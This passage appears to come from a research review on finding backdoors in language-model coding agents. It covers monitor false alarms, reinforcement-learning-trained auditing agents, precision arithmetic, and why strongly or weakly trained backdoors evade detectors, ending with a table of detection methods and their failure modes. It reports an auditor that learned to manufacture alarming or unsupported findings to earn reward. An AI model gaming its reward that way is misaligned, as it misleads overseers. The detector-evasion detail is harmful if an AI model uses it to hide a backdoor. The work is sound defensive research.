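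Even a very accurate monitor would raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 99 percent of triggered tasks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The trigger appears in 50 of the coding agent's million daily tasks, so the monitor would flag about 50 triggered tasks and 10,000 harmless ones a day.

### What auditing agents find

Unlike a fixed test, an auditing agent can follow a lead. If the coding agent gives an odd explanation for a network request, the auditor can change the task and see whether the request happens again. But a narrow backdoor gives no hint of its trigger in ordinary conversation, so the auditor may have to guess the phrase like any other tester.

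Training can improve these auditors. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to look for hidden behaviors in other models. In their first attempts, the reward depended on how worrying the findings were, or on a simple pass or fail, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

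They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and they made half of the training targets harmless. With this reward, the auditor's quality score rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives. It also began to run controlled experiments, varying one situation in several ways instead of pressing the target to confess.

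These scores provide little evidence about rare triggers. The researchers planted the hidden behaviors in the training targets' system prompts, so the instructions were present in every conversation, whereas a backdoor in the weights has no such text to uncover. The quality score also doesn't measure the share of hidden behaviors found.

The trained auditor did generalize to harder targets with fine-tuned behavior, taken from AuditBench, a benchmark that Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2026. However, Rosu and Wang report that Sheshadri and colleagues had found that existing auditing systems largely failed against targets they had trained to resist investigation.

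Zhang's experiments give a much less favorable picture. On the backdoors that ordinary rewards had strengthened, language-model auditors reached a precision of only 4.5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, so it depends partly on how common real cases are:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of cases with a backdoor, $t$ the share of those cases that the auditor flags, and $f$ the share of clean cases it wrongly flags. If one case in 1,000 has a backdoor, an auditor that flags 70 percent of those cases and 1.5 percent of clean ones would also have a precision of about 4.5 percent. Rosu and Wang's 99.6 and Zhang's 4.5 percent therefore measure different things and could both be accurate.

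An auditor with low precision can still be useful if the company can easily check its findings. The budget in the previous section allowed reruns of 52 suspicious tasks. At 4.5 percent precision, about two of those findings would be real, and comparing the full agent with the reference agent could separate them from the rest. Treating every alarm as proof would be a serious mistake, since about 50 of the 52 would be false.

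### Backdoors trained unusually strongly or weakly

A detector can do well on a benchmark because the benchmark's backdoors all came from similar training. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) tested this on small text classifiers, using 18 combinations of three detectors, three kinds of trigger and two datasets. In some models, Yan, Mo and colleagues planted the backdoor much more strongly than usual, with a higher learning rate and far more training. In others, they used less poison and a lower learning rate, and stopped training as soon as the backdoor worked well enough.

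Both changes made detection harder in 12 of the 18 combinations. In the worst case, one detector went from finding every backdoored model to finding none.

When the backdoor was strongly trained, almost nothing except the exact trigger produced the payload, so a gradient search had no slope to follow toward the trigger. When the backdoor was weakly trained, the search could approach the trigger, but the effect there was too small to look suspicious.

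Later researchers have only partly tested for this. Khilar trained two backdoored models at a quarter of the usual learning rate and two at twice the usual rate, and recovered the trigger from each one, but he kept the share of poisoned examples fixed. Hughes and colleagues varied the poisoned share between 1 and 10 percent but trained most of their models at 10 percent. Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the fine-tuning method and the random seed, but they always poisoned half of the training examples and trained every model until it stopped improving. Shen and colleagues used nearly the same training settings for all five backdoors.

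A supplier of poisoned environments can choose how many tasks to poison, but not the company's learning rate. The company may also accidentally train a backdoor unusually strongly or weakly by choosing settings that suit its own agent. Before relying on a detector, the company should test it on harmless planted backdoors like the one suggested in the previous section, trained at several strengths.

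The table compares the main methods for finding a trigger or hidden behavior.

| Method | Access needed | Triggers covered | Best result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying candidate strings | Ability to run the model, and a test for the payload | Words and phrases on the list | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations | Misses unlisted phrases; other strings may work equally well |
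| Gradient search (GCG) | Weights and a suspected payload | Short strings | 0% of planted triggers recovered | Finds general jailbreaks instead |
| Curvature scan | Weights and an internal signal for the behavior | Candidates on a list | 42% recovered | Misses more than half; needs a measurable signal |
| Scanner for leaked training text | Weights and a way to judge changed behavior | Fixed phrases that the model memorized | 36 of 41 fixed-output and 5 of 6 insecure-code models detected | May miss triggers without fixed wording |
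| Training the model to name its trigger | Weights, training data, a known payload and the ability to retrain | Mostly short, fixed phrases | Overlap of 0.54 to 1.00 with the true trigger | Other phrases that cause the payload also earn rewards |
| Reading weights | Weights, the base model and about six clean models | Phrases containing an ordinary word | A trigger token ranked first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Fails against attackers who control training; untested above 0.5 billion parameters |
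| Auditing agent | Conversation with the model, sometimes with tools | Behaviors that the auditor can provoke | Audit quality of 72.7, against 68.0 for Opus 4.6 | Targets trained to resist; 4.5% precision on backdoors strengthened by rewards |
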